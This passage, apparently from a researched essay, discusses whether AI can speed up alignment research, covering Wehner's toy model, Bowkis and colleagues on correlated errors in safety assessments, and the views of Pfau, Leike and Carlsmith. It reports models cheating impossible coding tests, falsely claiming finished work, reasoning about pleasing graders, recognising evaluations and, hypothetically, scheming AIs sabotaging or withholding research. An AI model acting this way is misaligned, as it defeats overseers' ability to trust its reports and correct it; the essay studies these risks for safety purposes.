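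This could matter a lot in practice, but it barely changes Wehner's result when counted as task length. If all five safety areas scored a perfect 10 for short tasks, the gap would fall only to 0.72. The commenter later decided that the point belonged under feedback, where it would have a larger effect. But quick feedback is less useful if it measures the wrong thing, and people still disagree about how well the short tests predict the behaviour of much stronger systems.

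Some safety work also benefits from large amounts of mediocre output. Another commenter gave the example of AI control, where researchers might want thousands of records of an AI trying to hide a vulnerability in some code. Even attempts that would fool only an amateur are useful. By contrast, a large number of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining would probably be useless to capabilities researchers, because each one takes time and computing power to test. So an AI with poor judgment might speed up AI control quite early, but it would do much less for alignment theory, which needs a few very good ideas.

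Humans also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal, as one reply to Griffin's note points out, so part of what looks like a weakness of AI may reflect how slow the field is. But people can work for years on a question with little feedback and still develop some judgment, whereas current AI training depends heavily on signals that developers can score. Unless that changes, the lack of feedback will hold AI back more than it does people.

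### Changing which research AI speeds up first

Wehner also recommends helping safety research catch up by turning more safety problems into ones with a clear measure of progress. For example, researchers could build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, and measure how often a proposed method detects or removes the flaw. They could also design better experiments for comparing scalable oversight methods, or simulated environments in which one AI tries to cause harm and another tries to stop it.

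Since feedback is the largest contributor to the gap, this looks like the most valuable step by far. But the scores reflect whether progress has clear criteria, not whether those criteria are good. For example, detecting a flaw that researchers planted may be much easier than detecting one that developed by itself. Safety research could score as high on feedback as capabilities research and still reveal little about the systems that matter. Griffin similarly asks how much progress on measurable goals contributes to goals that are hard to measure.

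leogao suggests looking for properties that are stronger than alignment but easier to verify. An engineer who can't calculate exactly how strong a beam has to be can use one that is obviously thicker than necessary. In the same way, developers might demand some property that guarantees alignment and is easy to check, even if it takes far more computing power to achieve. That would give them a way to turn extra resources into safety, which doesn't work if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. The difficulty is that nobody has found such a property. Even with a mathematical proof, someone has to decide which theorem to prove and argue that it really implies the system is safe.

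Wehner also suggests that researchers write detailed research proposals now, so that AI systems need less insight to carry them out. People would develop ideas and work out what could go wrong, and leave the engineering to AI. They could also publish their notes and failed experiments as training data. By his own scores, these steps can't help nearly as much as better feedback. Matching capabilities research's score on insight would close 0.38 points of safety research's gap, and matching its score on data would close only 0.08. Good proposals might still help more than these scores suggest, because an AI could start on them as soon as it is capable enough.

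Companies could also give safety researchers early access to new models. Wehner gives the example of a company that uses each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. In the toy model, if that month postpones the danger and the AI makes safety research ten times faster, the company gets as much safety work done as people alone would do in ten months. With a speed-up of 2.7, it gets a bit less than three months' worth. The company could repeat this with every new model, but only if its safety researchers have work ready for it. Competitors might also use the month to catch up, and then the danger wouldn't arrive any later.

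He would also like companies to commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. His scores suggest that safety research depends less on computing power than capabilities research does, but that could change once AI systems do the work, because every extra AI researcher needs computing power to run. In a forum comment, Scher says there is a more than 20% chance that effective altruist funders should be saving significant money to pay for it. He expects they could spend hundreds of millions of dollars speeding up alignment research once AI can do all of it. While AI can do only part, he thinks they could usefully spend less, perhaps tens of millions, but their actions would be more likely to matter.

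Of these measures, Wehner is most excited about building tools for automated safety research now, because people would find out what goes wrong and could fix it. Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same case in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, and thinks using AI for safety work should already be a priority. The danger is that the same tools speed up capabilities research, because software that helps an AI design, run and analyse safety experiments could do much the same for other machine learning experiments. Wehner admits this risk is significant but believes safety research would gain much more.

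He gives no estimate, but the toy model shows how much spillover is tolerable. Suppose a tool brings AI help with safety research forward by a year. If that help makes research ten times faster, the tool increases the total work done as long as it brings the danger forward by less than about 11 months. If the help makes research 2.7 times faster, the limit is about seven and a half months. Tools built for safety research seem unlikely to speed up the danger that much, since AI companies have strong reasons to build their own tools for capabilities research anyway. But this calculation counts only alignment research. Legislators and diplomats would have less time if the danger came sooner, and the tool wouldn't make up for any of that loss.

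## The case that AI-assisted safety research would mislead

The toy model assumes that all alignment work is sound, whether humans or AI did it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the AI's work will be sound. They think AI could arrive in time to help, produce research quickly and satisfy its human reviewers, and still lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI.

They set aside two more familiar ways the plan could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage the research. Or people and AIs might find no way to align the next system, but they would know they had failed and could hold it back.

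### A chain of assessments

Developers start with an AI agent, Agent 0, that they have good reason to think isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to develop ways to align its successor, Agent 1, and to gather evidence about whether those methods worked. The researchers use that evidence to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor is able to align it.

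The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If assessors give many systems a 2% chance of scheming, about 2% of them should turn out to be scheming. Because Agent 1 will do research on Agent 2, the assessors also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2 in the same way. An overconfident early assessment can therefore make later ones unreliable.

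At first, people would do most of the difficult judging. Agents would run experiments, build test scenarios and monitor other models, while humans chose the targets and combined the evidence. Later, agents would invent their own research methods and measures of progress and write more of the assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues compare the humans at that stage to a funding body judging the results of a grant. If an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, all the research that later agents optimise against that measure inherits the flaw.

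AI companies already build on earlier assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, compared it with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The report concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't raise the risk from early-stage misalignment above the level already assessed for Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk.

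In both cases the new model was no more capable overall than the old one, which makes the comparison easier than at the steps in the chain where capability increased. Anthropic also tested the new models directly. Still, if it was wrong about Mythos Preview, some of the reassurance about Opus 4.8 is wrong too.

### Judging what the evidence means

Producing an assessment involves two hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely test a very capable AI where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge how much substitutes, such as honesty tests or model organisms, reveal about it. They also have to combine many results into one probability, which requires knowing how much the results depend on each other. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues add the task of deciding which research directions deserve people and money.

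OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, makes a judgment of this kind. It says OpenAI had no evidence that the model had the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy it would need to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI based this partly on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which tests models at a computer's command line, and partly on how often the model lost track of long tasks in internal use. That seems a reasonable basis for GPT-5.5, but it relies heavily on what the model can't do, and that kind of evidence will run out as models improve. Assessors will then have to argue that a model capable of sabotage wouldn't attempt it, which is much harder to test.

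Human experts are often bad at judging research too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists recover from such mistakes because they keep testing each other's ideas. Alignment researchers lack the safe outcome feedback that Griffin describes, so they might discover a mistake only after deploying an AI system.

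Bowkis and colleagues therefore accept that human alignment research contains undetected errors. Their argument against handing the research to AI depends on AI errors being harder to find than human ones.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want to please their reviewers, but training optimises an AI for approval much more strongly than a career optimises a person.

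AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Renaming the file is easy, but models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and the same information could leak in ways that a reviewer would never check. This reason partly conflicts with the previous one, since training on approval should remove strange mistakes that reviewers do notice. Reviewers may also learn an AI's habits, which could help them notice more of these mistakes.

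Copies of one AI share their weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Agents trained against the same reward model (an AI that scores their answers) inherit its biases. Agents also produce a great deal of research. An assessment that cites thousands of studies has more room for hidden connections between them, and its reviewers will hurry.

Finally, an alignment solution for superintelligent AI may rely on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI found in huge amounts of data. Reviewers would then have no way to find an error. This matters much less for the next few generations of AI, whose research people can still follow.

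Bowkis and colleagues don't measure any of these effects. It seems close to certain that the AIs would share weights and produce large volumes of work, but how much their strange mistakes would matter is unknown.

The evidence cited for this case includes figures on how current models behave when a coding task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures match the companies' own results, but the details make them less alarming. Opus 4.7 cheated at the 45% rate under ordinary instructions. When testers told it not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5%, while the same instruction lowered Opus 4.6's rate only from 45% to 37.5%.

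Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before release, found that the model lied 29% of the time on a single impossible programming task. GPT-5.4 had lied 7% of the time on that task and GPT-5.3 Codex 10%. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of whether the model conceals or misrepresents important information. Still, the rise from 7% to 29% shows that a newer model can be worse than the one before.

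More recent results are mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5.

Testers could catch all this behaviour because they knew the right answer, for example that the task was impossible. So the figures show that models sometimes present failed work as finished, but not that such work would get past reviewers. A finding about Opus 4.8 is closer to that concern. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in writing about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Researchers found signs of such reasoning in its internal activity in about 0.5% of episodes, though that figure includes cases Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour, but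 reviewers who read only what the model wrote would have missed some of this reasoning.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant behaves like one of the many characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could mislead in the same direction.

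Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that before any studies there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, or odds of one to four. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming one passes each study half the time, so each pass halves the odds. After ten passes the odds are one to 4,096, or about 0.02%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that any agent would pass all ten if the assumption is false. A scheming agent then has a 10% chance of passing that way and about a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. Ten passes therefore reduce the odds of scheming only about tenfold, which leaves about a 2.5% chance, a hundred times higher than the first answer.

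| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | less than 0.0001% | 2.4% |

With the shared assumption, the first five studies greatly reduce the chance of scheming, and the next fifteen barely change it. No number of them can bring it below about 2.4%. A single further study that doesn't rely on the assumption would cut it from 2.5% to 1.2%. Checking the assumption would help even more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten studies would be less than 0.3%.

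The 2.5% is also the risk for only one agent. If ten generations in a row each carried that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them was scheming would be about 22%.

Unlike in the example, real assessors would often not know what the assumption is or how likely it is to be false. Some connections between papers are obvious, such as a shared method for reading a model's internal activity. Others come from biases that the AI researchers, or their human reviewers, have in common. Papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

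An assessor could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, but these techniques can only help with connections that somebody has thought of.

### Pfau's exchange with Leike

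Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's co-authors, put a similar case to Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. Like Leike, he is optimistic that AI will soon greatly speed up alignment research. But he thinks undetected errors are a more serious obstacle than models' average research taste.

He argued that people can trust human science because different groups work separately, make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field, the whole field could make the same mistake and nobody would be well placed to notice. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the work while humans still evaluate the important results and can change the AI's instructions to avoid the errors they find.

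That would deal with errors that people can recognise once they see them. It would help less with the errors that worry Pfau, which reviewers would miss because they share the AI's mistaken assumption or because the AI's training favoured whatever looked right to them. Leike's post also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes and bugs, but a replication by the same model may well repeat its misjudgments, just as an eleventh study relying on the same assumption would in the example above.

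Pfau also argued that judgment is spread throughout the work, so no one can inspect it as a separate stage. A model writing new research code makes dozens of small choices about how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Checking all of them would take too much work, and checking only the tasks that look fuzzy would miss the choices made in other tasks. Leike replied that most of these choices arguably don't matter much. But he said that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points, that there hadn't been much progress on it, and that he would like more people to work on it.

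Leike is probably right about most of the choices. Using a logarithmic scale in a chart, for example, rarely determines whether a system is safe. But choosing which transcripts to include could change a study's result, and a reviewer can't always tell in advance which choices could have that effect.

Pfau also expected human examples to become a weaker guide. Mathematicians have written many explanations of their proofs, so a model that learns to prove theorems can also learn how a good explanation relates to a proof. Once models work beyond what humans have done, there are no such examples, and developers have to rely more on which outputs people prefer, which Pfau considers a much shakier signal. Leike answered that automating alignment research at a human level doesn't require going far beyond human ability, and that companies can collect the data they need from alignment researchers.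 He would leave it to the automated researcher to work out how to go much further.

Pfau replied that he was more worried about models becoming very good in ways that people can't understand. A new PhD student mostly relies on calculations and on experiments suggested by earlier work, while an established researcher has an intuition for what will be useful that they often can't explain. A model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could develop such an intuition quickly. People would then have to let it choose the research direction for reasons they couldn't follow, or overrule it and lose much of the speed.

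Leike and Pfau disagree less than they appear to. Leike is mainly describing the period when people can still read and judge the AI's research, and Pfau is worried about how soon that period ends. If it lasts long enough to build an alignment MVP, Leike's answers are fairly good. But they depend on the MVP being trustworthy when it moves on to work that people can't judge, and people would have to establish that it is while they can still judge its work.

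### Objections on LessWrong

One commenter on the paper's LessWrong summary thought the paper overemphasised false confidence. The commenter argued that people who delegate work usually trust the results less than their own and change their minds less because of them. Researchers would know that some AI-written research was bad without knowing which, so they would discount all of it. The commenter imagined millions of AI-written papers that looked as good as human ones, but with so little trust in them that people learned only as much as from thousands of human papers. The main loss would then be productivity, and people would stay close to their prior beliefs.

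Most careful researchers would probably discount AI research in this way, but a general discount doesn't solve the problem in the example. Suppose an assessor distrusts AI research and lets each study reduce the odds of scheming by only a fifth instead of a half. After ten studies the estimate is still 2.6%, which is about right, but after thirty it is 0.03%. The discount only delays overconfidence unless the assessor also considers what the studies have in common, and AI makes it easy to produce more studies. The people who decide on deployment may also be less cautious than the researchers, or may want to hear good news.

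A reply to this comment described an attempt to build a better way to review agents' work. Each project would come with its hypothesis, a one-click way to repeat the experiment, and a display of the assumptions and datasets it shared with other projects. If three projects used the same flawed dataset, a reviewer would see that all three were in doubt. A second agent might try to prove the first one wrong. The person building it hadn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual workflow.

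Another commenter, who works on testing robots and other physical AI, argued that the hard part is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered and keep looking for missing ones, rather than relying on a single overall judgment of whether a system is safe. Many failures can be checked for in ordinary ways once someone has found them. The commenter accepted that this doesn't solve how to combine correlated evidence, and thought the hardest cases would be systems that change their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

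A more sceptical reader wondered whether the paper considered only a naive kind of automation, in which AIs run safety tests on their successors. Many people hope instead that AIs will build a whole theory of alignment, doing perhaps centuries of human work in years. A good theory could make assessments much easier, as physics makes it easier to predict whether a bridge will hold. But someone would have to judge whether the theory was right, which would be hard if it relied on arguments that people can't follow.

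Other comments suggested that the problem might be worse than combining results badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Combining the numbers better probably wouldn't have helped, because they all came from that period. In aviation, aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its designers had specified. Outside researchers who studied how pilots and machines work together had to explain how crews became confused about what the autopilot was doing. The commenter worries that automated alignment research may also need someone to ask whether it is measuring the right thing, and that nobody inside the process will have a reason to.

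### Why scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this

One of the two main possible solutions is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgment follows. The other is scalable oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with splitting an overall safety assessment into smaller questions and combining the answers.

Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions will still leave some that are matters of judgment. For example, an assessor might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a model deliberately made deceptive is to an agent that may or may not be deceptive. Experts could disagree, and if the assessor is wrong, every assessment that cites the experiment is affected. Existing methods for splitting up the work mostly assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Splitting still helps if the pieces are easier to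 judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The other difficulty is combining the answers. In a debate between two AIs, the claim breaks down into steps of a deductive argument, which fails if the judge finds that one essential step is false. An overall safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. In the example above, a judge could check all ten studies, correctly conclude that each one halves the odds, and still reach an answer a hundred times too low. Current methods have no satisfactory step for finding the assumption the studies share.

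Better human judgment would help somewhat. Companies could select and train judges, or use the Delphi method, in which experts revise their views over several rounds after seeing what the others think. Bowkis and colleagues expect this not to be enough, because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes.

They propose research that could start now, using problems where somebody knows the answer. Some tasks are easy for an expert to judge and hard for everyone else, so researchers can see whether a method helps non-experts agree with the expert. They can also use studies completed after a model's training data ends, whose results the model hasn't seen. Researchers could use such problems to test new oversight methods on pieces of evidence that are connected in complicated ways, or to check whether agents can correctly predict events that depend on each other.

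Another proposal is to have an agent distil a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve as many of its findings as possible. Researchers would score the distillation by how well a different agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. People would then have a few studies to check instead of thousands. This might work well for keeping up with the research, but if the original studies shared a false assumption, a faithful distillation would preserve it.

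The most direct proposed test is a red-team exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would produce a list of the errors that get through each kind of review. Planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces, but even a rough measure of how many errors reviewers miss would be much better than current guesses.

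### What false confidence does to the time available

Suppose, for simplicity, that all human research in the toy model is sound but only half of the AI-assisted work is. The original schedule then produces eight units of sound work, though it seems to produce 13. This has the same effect as a weaker speed-up, so delaying both dates by two years adds 25% more work instead of 15%. If only a tenth of the AI-assisted work is sound, AI help adds nothing.

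People who distrust AI research may also want to use more of a delay to find out how far they can trust it. A year of AI-assisted work is worth five units if half of it is sound and nine if nine-tenths is. A year spent on better review methods would make up for the research it displaced if it raised the sound share from half to a bit more than 60%.

All this assumes that people know how much of the work is sound. If they don't, they may stop too early. Suppose a company agrees not to deploy an agent until the estimated chance that it is scheming falls below 1%, and its AI researchers finish one study a month. If the company treats the studies in the earlier example as independent, its estimate falls to 0.8% after five months and it deploys the agent, when the real figure is 3.1%. If it knew about the shared assumption, it would know that more studies of the same kind could never bring the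 estimate below 1%. It would have to wait for a different kind of evidence, and in the example two such studies would be enough.

Slow progress on fuzzy tasks makes this mistake more likely. AI systems would become good at repeating the same kind of study well before they became good at noticing what the studies had in common. A company could then have a large and growing number of reassuring results just when it most needed someone to question them. Its rivals and investors would be pressing it to move on, and a researcher who wanted to wait would have to argue against those results.

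## The case that enough alignment research can be checked

A lot of alignment research doesn't involve an overall safety assessment. A researcher can change how a model is trained, run the new version and see what it does differently. Carlsmith bases much of his optimism on this kind of work. He expects AI to automate the experimental part of alignment research first, and he thinks people could then use huge numbers of AI-run experiments to improve their methods for judging the conceptual part.

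### Starting with the experiments

Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is about as hard to judge as physics, biology or neuroscience, where people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over other scientists. They can read every number inside a model, change any of them and run the altered version. Their experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow. The experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do. That could change if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, because researchers would then have to try many kinds of pretraining, which takes a lot of computing power.

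One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it, which exposed a problem with a method that people might have hoped to use. If automated researchers can produce many results like that, they could save people from a lot of plausible mistakes.

The obvious objection is that nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize power and see what it does (the King Lear problem). Carlsmith agrees, but he points out that people often predict behaviour in situations they have never observed. Before ever handing his friend Bob a butcher knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. This is a good answer to the claim that experiments can't support predictions about untested cases. It is less reassuring about AI, because our trust in Bob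 rests partly on what we know about people in general, and we have much less experience with AI systems. Unlike Bob, an AI may also be trying to work out whether it is being tested.

### Judging the output and judging the process

People can judge a piece of work by examining it, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking at how it was produced, which he calls process-focused evaluation. For example, to decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could try to follow the physics, or you could look at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

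Most real judgments use both. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss bugs the programmer hid on purpose, so it works well only if the reviewer has some reason to trust the programmer.

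This is a problem even for AI research that is no better than human research. People who can judge a colleague's alignment research may have to examine equally good work by an AI more carefully, because they usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research and may have less evidence of this for the AI.

People also disagree about which human alignment research is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, has complained that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although both were honest. If experts can't agree on this, it isn't clear who should judge whether an AI has reached the level of a top expert.

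As research becomes harder to judge directly, researchers have to rely more on evidence about how it was produced. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, and trying to read an AI's reasoning and motives from the inside. With good enough tools, researchers might learn that an AI was trying its best even when they couldn't follow its research. That would rule out sabotage but not the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because an AI can try its best and still be wrong.

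### A ladder of harder problems

The simplest way to study how behaviour carries over is a ladder test. Suppose people can check an AI's answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. Carlsmith imagines AI systems running enormous numbers of these tests on many kinds of task, then looking for patterns that predict when good behaviour carries over.

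He warns that the ladder doesn't work on schemers, since a schemer could behave well on the levels people can check and badly on the next one. But the ladder can also mislead when no model is scheming. One model might learn to answer physics problems correctly, and another to give whatever answer its graders will accept. On levels 1 and 2 the graders are always right, so the two models give the same answers. On level 3 the graders accept some wrong answers, and the second model gives them.

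Researchers could improve the test by including grading mistakes at the lower levels. They could have people who understand only level 1 grade the level 2 problems, train the model on those grades, and ask experts to check the answers separately. If the model kept giving correct answers when the graders preferred wrong ones, that would be much better evidence about level 3. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight on tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people don't, and those tasks would suit this test.

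Another process-focused approach is to train an AI to imitate a particular top researcher so closely that people would trust it on questions they can't check. If this worked, it would quickly produce an alignment MVP. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether it would work, especially with the limited data available on any one person.

### Tests for conceptual work

A ladder needs rungs that people can check, and philosophy and futurism have few of them. Carlsmith suggests several ways to create some, so that automated researchers could find out which oversight methods help people judge conceptual work:

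- Researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the mistakes, and see whether AI help lets them find the mistakes.
- One AI could argue for an answer that researchers know is true and another for a false one, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer ends up with the right one.
- AI systems could forecast events that happened after their training data ends. Researchers could also train models only on data up to some earlier date, which would cost much more.
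- Researchers could build a simple simulated civilisation, ask for predictions about it, and run it forward to see what happens.

They could also use recent research that an AI hasn't seen, as in the string theory test described earlier. Philosophers agree more about whether an argument is new or an objection is strong than about the big questions, so tests in philosophy could use those narrower judgments.

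Forecasting seems especially relevant because an overall safety assessment is a forecast. Forecasts are also easy to score if there are enough of them. Suppose an AI gave each of 500 past events a 2% chance. If it is well calibrated, about ten of them happened. If 20 happened, the AI is probably underestimating small risks by about half. With only 50 forecasts, the expected numbers would be one and two, which are too close to show whether the AI is well calibrated. Developers will make far fewer than 500 overall safety assessments, so an AI would have to learn calibration on other questions and transfer it to safety assessments.

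This research takes time that people could spend on alignment directly. In the toy model, cutting the share of alignment work that stays at human speed from 30% to 15% raises the overall speed-up from 2.7 to about 4.3. If researchers have one year of AI help before dangerous AI arrives, and they stop all other work to develop better ways of judging conceptual research, they gain time overall only if they finish within a bit over four months. With two years, they have nearly nine months. Carlsmith's route therefore needs a reasonably long gap between useful AI help and dangerous AI. Better methods would also make the remaining work more reliable, which this calculation leaves out.

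### Would a dangerous AI be able to do the research?

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of human control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, because an AI that took over would probably eventually have to align the systems it built with its own goals. If he's right, someone will probably have an AI with this ability for at least some period before a loss of control. They would then need to elicit that ability safely.

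The claim is most plausible if taking control requires a lot of judgment. An AI might cause a catastrophe through excellent hacking and sheer numbers while still being a poor alignment researcher, but in that case slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks wouldn't delay the danger much. People who expect a long delay because takeover requires good judgment should accept that an AI capable of takeover would also have the judgment to do alignment research.

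That doesn't guarantee much time to use the ability. "Some period" could mean a few weeks, and an AI can be capable of good research without producing any. Carlsmith counts an AI as capable of a task if a different prompt or a small amount of extra training would get it to do it well. Drawing out that ability might still take a lot of preparation.

Scheming would make it much harder to get useful alignment research from AIs. A scheming AI could hold back its best ideas, and people can't reward research they never see. Einstein could have kept relativity to himself, even if other physicists were good at recognising correct theories. The AI could also sabotage alignment research while doing excellent capabilities research. Dangerous AI would then arrive on schedule, but without AI help on alignment, which is the worst case in the toy model's table.

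Humans' good record of judging science is also less reassuring here, because scientists have rarely faced colleagues who were trying to mislead the whole field. Carlsmith wonders whether a team of biologists somewhat better than today's best could convince other biologists that they had cured cancer when they hadn't. He expects people's intuitions to differ.

Carlsmith sees three ways to get good research anyway. The first is that the early systems might not scheme. He thinks it quite unlikely that current models do, and if AI can do top-level research soon, the systems doing it will probably be similar models trained in similar ways. An AI that works on one limited experiment at a time may not need long-term goals of its own. Some people believe that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default. Carlsmith notes that this view implies strong predictions about what science non-scheming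 systems can do, so it should become easier to assess as models take on harder research.

The second is that researchers could learn to detect and prevent scheming, with help from AI systems that aren't yet good enough to be an alignment MVP. The third is that they could get useful work out of AI systems that may be scheming, by checking all their output very thoroughly and closing off their opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds this scary and would use it only temporarily. It is much more promising for experiments than for conceptual work, because people who can't trust the AI doing the research have to rely entirely on judging the research itself.

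### Leike's case for optimism

Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", in January 2026. He had been quite worried in early 2025. The first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning often cheated on tests or lied, and he wrote an internal Anthropic memo about it. He now says the memo didn't age well.

His main evidence comes from automated auditing. An AI agent puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to improve alignment. In tests for harmful actions by AI agents,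 such as blackmail, misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

If models recognise that they are being tested, measured improvements in their behaviour could be misleading. Anthropic checked for this effect by examining models' internals, and Leike's best guess is that it plays a fairly minor role. For Opus 4.5, the team found a training dataset that had made the model much better at recognising tests. After they removed it, the final model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less.

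In the comments, one reader asked whether Anthropic might be treating the symptoms of misalignment rather than the cause. Leike replied that he would be pretty sceptical if automated auditing were the only evidence, but he also cited fixed tests, interpretability tools, reports from millions of users, and how hard researchers had to push models to make them misaligned on purpose. Most of this evidence comes from one company's work on its own models over about six months. Mixed results from later models, such as GPT-5.5's higher rate of lying on an impossible task, suggest that progress isn't always so steady.

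Leike also warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models do. He doesn't think they know how to align a superintelligence, but he thinks they only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could read its work, since it's in their own field. If companies can train the model on data from their own alignment researchers, as Leike told Pfau, it needs to generalise much less than a superintelligence would.

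He thinks researchers can already measure progress in several areas. Automated auditing measures the alignment of released models, and automated red teaming measures progress on control. For scalable oversight and some related areas, researchers use a score called performance gap recovered. They train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers, then compare its performance with the supervisor's and with that of the same strong model trained on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between those two baselines that the model closes, so 0% means it does no better than its supervisor and 100% means it does as well as when trained on correct answers. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide, let AI systems optimise against it, and revise it each time a system finds a way to cheat.

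Another reader objected that this number doesn't reflect what makes the problem hard. That seems partly right, because researchers need correct answers to calculate it and so can use it only on tasks where they don't really need the method. Like the ladder test, it is useful as evidence about tasks where correct answers aren't available, and it has the same limits.

Leike's team focused much of its 2025 scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress, and nobody is sure why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit much from reasoning, so the team's techniques had little to improve. If that's true, the techniques remain largely untested on the kind of judgment that alignment research requires.

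He suggests that companies could work around weak research taste by writing training examples of good taste, or by letting AI systems try many ideas, most of them uninteresting, and picking out the best results afterwards. He also thinks automating only the engineering would help a lot, because researchers currently spend very little of their time on decisions that depend on taste.

The toy model supports this last point. If taste takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else ten times faster, the overall speed-up is about 6.9, compared with 2.7 when the slow share is 30%. But researchers would then spend about a third of their time on taste, because they would have many more results to interpret. Trying many poor ideas would give them even more to sort through.

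AI help was still far from that level at the end of 2025. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts, but in an informal poll around the time of Opus 4.5's release, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up only 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were right about that trade, the tools made the remaining people roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

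### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

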